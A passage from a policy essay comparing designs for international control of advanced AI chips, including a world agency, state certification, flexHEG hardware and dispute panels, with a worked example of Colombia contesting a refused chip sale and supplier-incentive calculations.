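The opposite of a small supplier club might be an agency in which every state takes part. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an AI body modelled on the IAEA. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published the same year, set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

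If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote and a simple majority decided, every state's index would be 1/193, so Kenya would have as much formal power as the United States. No other design considered here would give outside states so large a share. But this design would disperse authority among governments rather than people, since Tuvalu would have as much power as India. It would also let a single body set the rules for the whole world.

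An actual agency would probably treat states less equally. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where decisions are highly political, and that routine inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check only the states without nuclear weapons. They also expect leading AI states to fear that international inspectors would learn their companies' secrets. An agency without factories also could not supply chips itself. If it ruled that the Netherlands must approve a sale, the Dutch government could ignore the ruling unless other states were willing to punish it. An agency that controlled the factories could enforce its decision, but it would be the powerful world authority that many people want to avoid.

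Having no joint control would not return power to outside states either. Each supplier would still have its own export laws, and the American rule would still apply to the data centre in Malaysia. If the suppliers also repealed those laws, companies would decide who got the chips, and a state such as Kenya has no vote on how Nvidia fills its orders. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

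| Design | Who writes the standard | Who votes on changes | Where a refused state can appeal | What limits a supplier's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Member states | Not settled | No stated route | Possible checks on stronger members |
| Certification of states | An international organization | Its board, which includes outside states | Perhaps the board | Very little, as a certificate does not guarantee a sale |
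| Weekly signatures | No detailed standard | Three international bodies | No stated route | Stopping one state's chips stops everyone's, but sales are still optional |
| Multi-party chip rules | The approvers | The approvers, perhaps with a bloc of small states | Its approver, if it has one | Shared rules for existing chips, but not for sales |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, with a technical body | The United States and China | A dispute process | A presumption that parties may buy chips |
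| World agency | All member states | All member states | The agency | Pressure from other states |
| No joint control | Each government for itself | Nobody jointly | The supplier's own procedures | The supplier's own law |

A world agency is therefore the most centralized option if one counts rule-making bodies, but the least centralized if one counts participating states. Critics who mainly object to exclusion should prefer it to the present system, while those who fear any body powerful enough to control AI everywhere may reasonably dislike both.

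Joint control is not clearly the safest option. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated several possible futures for the danger of locking the world into something harmful, such as a global authoritarian regime. They rated the danger high if the United States raced to control AI alone, but medium both for an internationally agreed halt and for a world with light regulation. These are the judgements of two MIRI researchers who favour the halt, yet even they give it no advantage over light regulation on this risk. They prefer it because they think it would greatly reduce the risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI, so someone who doubted those dangers would have much less reason to accept it.

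### Colombia and a disputed finding

Suppose Colombia orders 20,000 advanced chips for a public data centre. International inspectors test whether its regulator would notice a customer training an unlicensed model, and conclude that it would miss one attempt in five. Colombia says the inspectors tested old software and the true figure is one in fifty, but the suppliers refuse to sell.

If Colombia lost its certificate under the certification scheme, every certified state might have to stop selling it chips and buying its AI products. Colombia could take the case to the board, but the voting rule could easily matter more than the evidence about the software. Suppose the board has fifteen members, five of them suppliers. To regain its certificate without any supplier's vote, Colombia would need eight of the other ten members under a simple majority rule and all ten under a two-thirds rule.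 Under a consensus rule, any supplier could block it.

A more practical option is to accept help. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyz aviation, the international aviation body and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and the problem was resolved. Colombia could similarly let the organization monitor the data centre. That works well if the finding was right, but if it was wrong, Colombia has given up some control over its own regulation to fix a fault that did not exist. Either way, the United States could still refuse the sale for another reason.

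An independent panel could require the United States to justify that refusal. Under the World Trade Organization's strong version of this procedure, a panel's report normally takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But since December 2019, a losing government has been able to block a final ruling by appealing to a body that can no longer hear cases, because the United States stopped the appointment of new appeal judges. A chip panel would need protection against blocked appointments, for instance by letting judges stay until their successors took office.

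With flexHEG chips, the quality of Colombia's regulator would matter much less, because the chips would block the training of any oversized model that had not passed the required tests. If Colombia thought a test was unfair, the bloc of smaller states would need the signatures of the United States, China and the EU to change it. In the meantime, Colombia's hospitals could keep running their approved models, and nobody could switch off only Colombia's chips unless the chips needed individual licences.

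But this protection begins only once Colombia has the chips, which the suppliers have refused to ship. Certification would give Colombia a way to contest that refusal, and the hardware could make a supplier less nervous about reversing it. Colombia would probably do best with both, plus a binding promise that suppliers would sell to any state that met the standard.

### Whether suppliers would bind themselves

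The suppliers' leverage will probably shrink as China and others develop substitutes. O'Keefe acknowledges that the suppliers' lead may not be very stable, and that Chips for Peace would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. Suppliers therefore have a reason to trade some power now for lasting rules.

A rough calculation shows why supplier states might still hesitate to share control. Suppose unrestricted control over chips is worth 100 to a supplier this year and loses a fifth of its value each year, while a shared agreement would be worth a steady 50 a year. The agreement is worth more over ten years (500 compared with 446), but unrestricted control is worth more over four (295 compared with 200). A government that expects to face voters in four years may therefore prefer unrestricted control, even if the country would do better with the agreement.

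The agreement could also lose its value once Brazil can buy good chips elsewhere, because Brazil might then ignore rules it had accepted only to get chips. Suppliers who foresee this will be less willing to make concessions now to get Brazil to sign. Certification would partly solve this, because a state that left would lose access to export markets for its AI products even if it no longer needed anyone's chips. Another partial solution is to write rules that Brazil would want to keep, which is a good reason to let Brazil help write them.

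Aarne and Petrie give a different reason for restraint, based on a race between two powers. They assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, that breaking an agreement first gives a 75 per cent chance of winning, and that an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If losing is worth nothing and a catastrophe is no worse than losing, breaking the agreement first has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. If a catastrophe is much worse than losing, as it surely is, keeping the agreement is better. This reasoning explains why the United States and China might bind themselves to each other, but it gives neither country the same reason to share a vote with Kenya, which is not in the race.

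Outside states can offer help with enforcement as well as restraint. Suppliers need these states' customs officers to stop smuggling and their regulators to watch local data centres. O'Keefe argues that broad cooperation would make the controls work better, and a government is more likely to cooperate with rules it helped make. For now, Washington seems to think it can get enough cooperation by threatening to withhold chips, and it has opposed giving international bodies this kind of authority.

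The United States' allies may be more interested. The Dutch government has spent much of 2026 trying to stop American lawmakers from deciding what ASML can sell, and a procedure that checked the strongest member would help the Netherlands first. The Dutch would be more likely to get one if they sought it with Japan, South Korea and some of the large buyers, though those buyers would presumably want the same protection against the Dutch.
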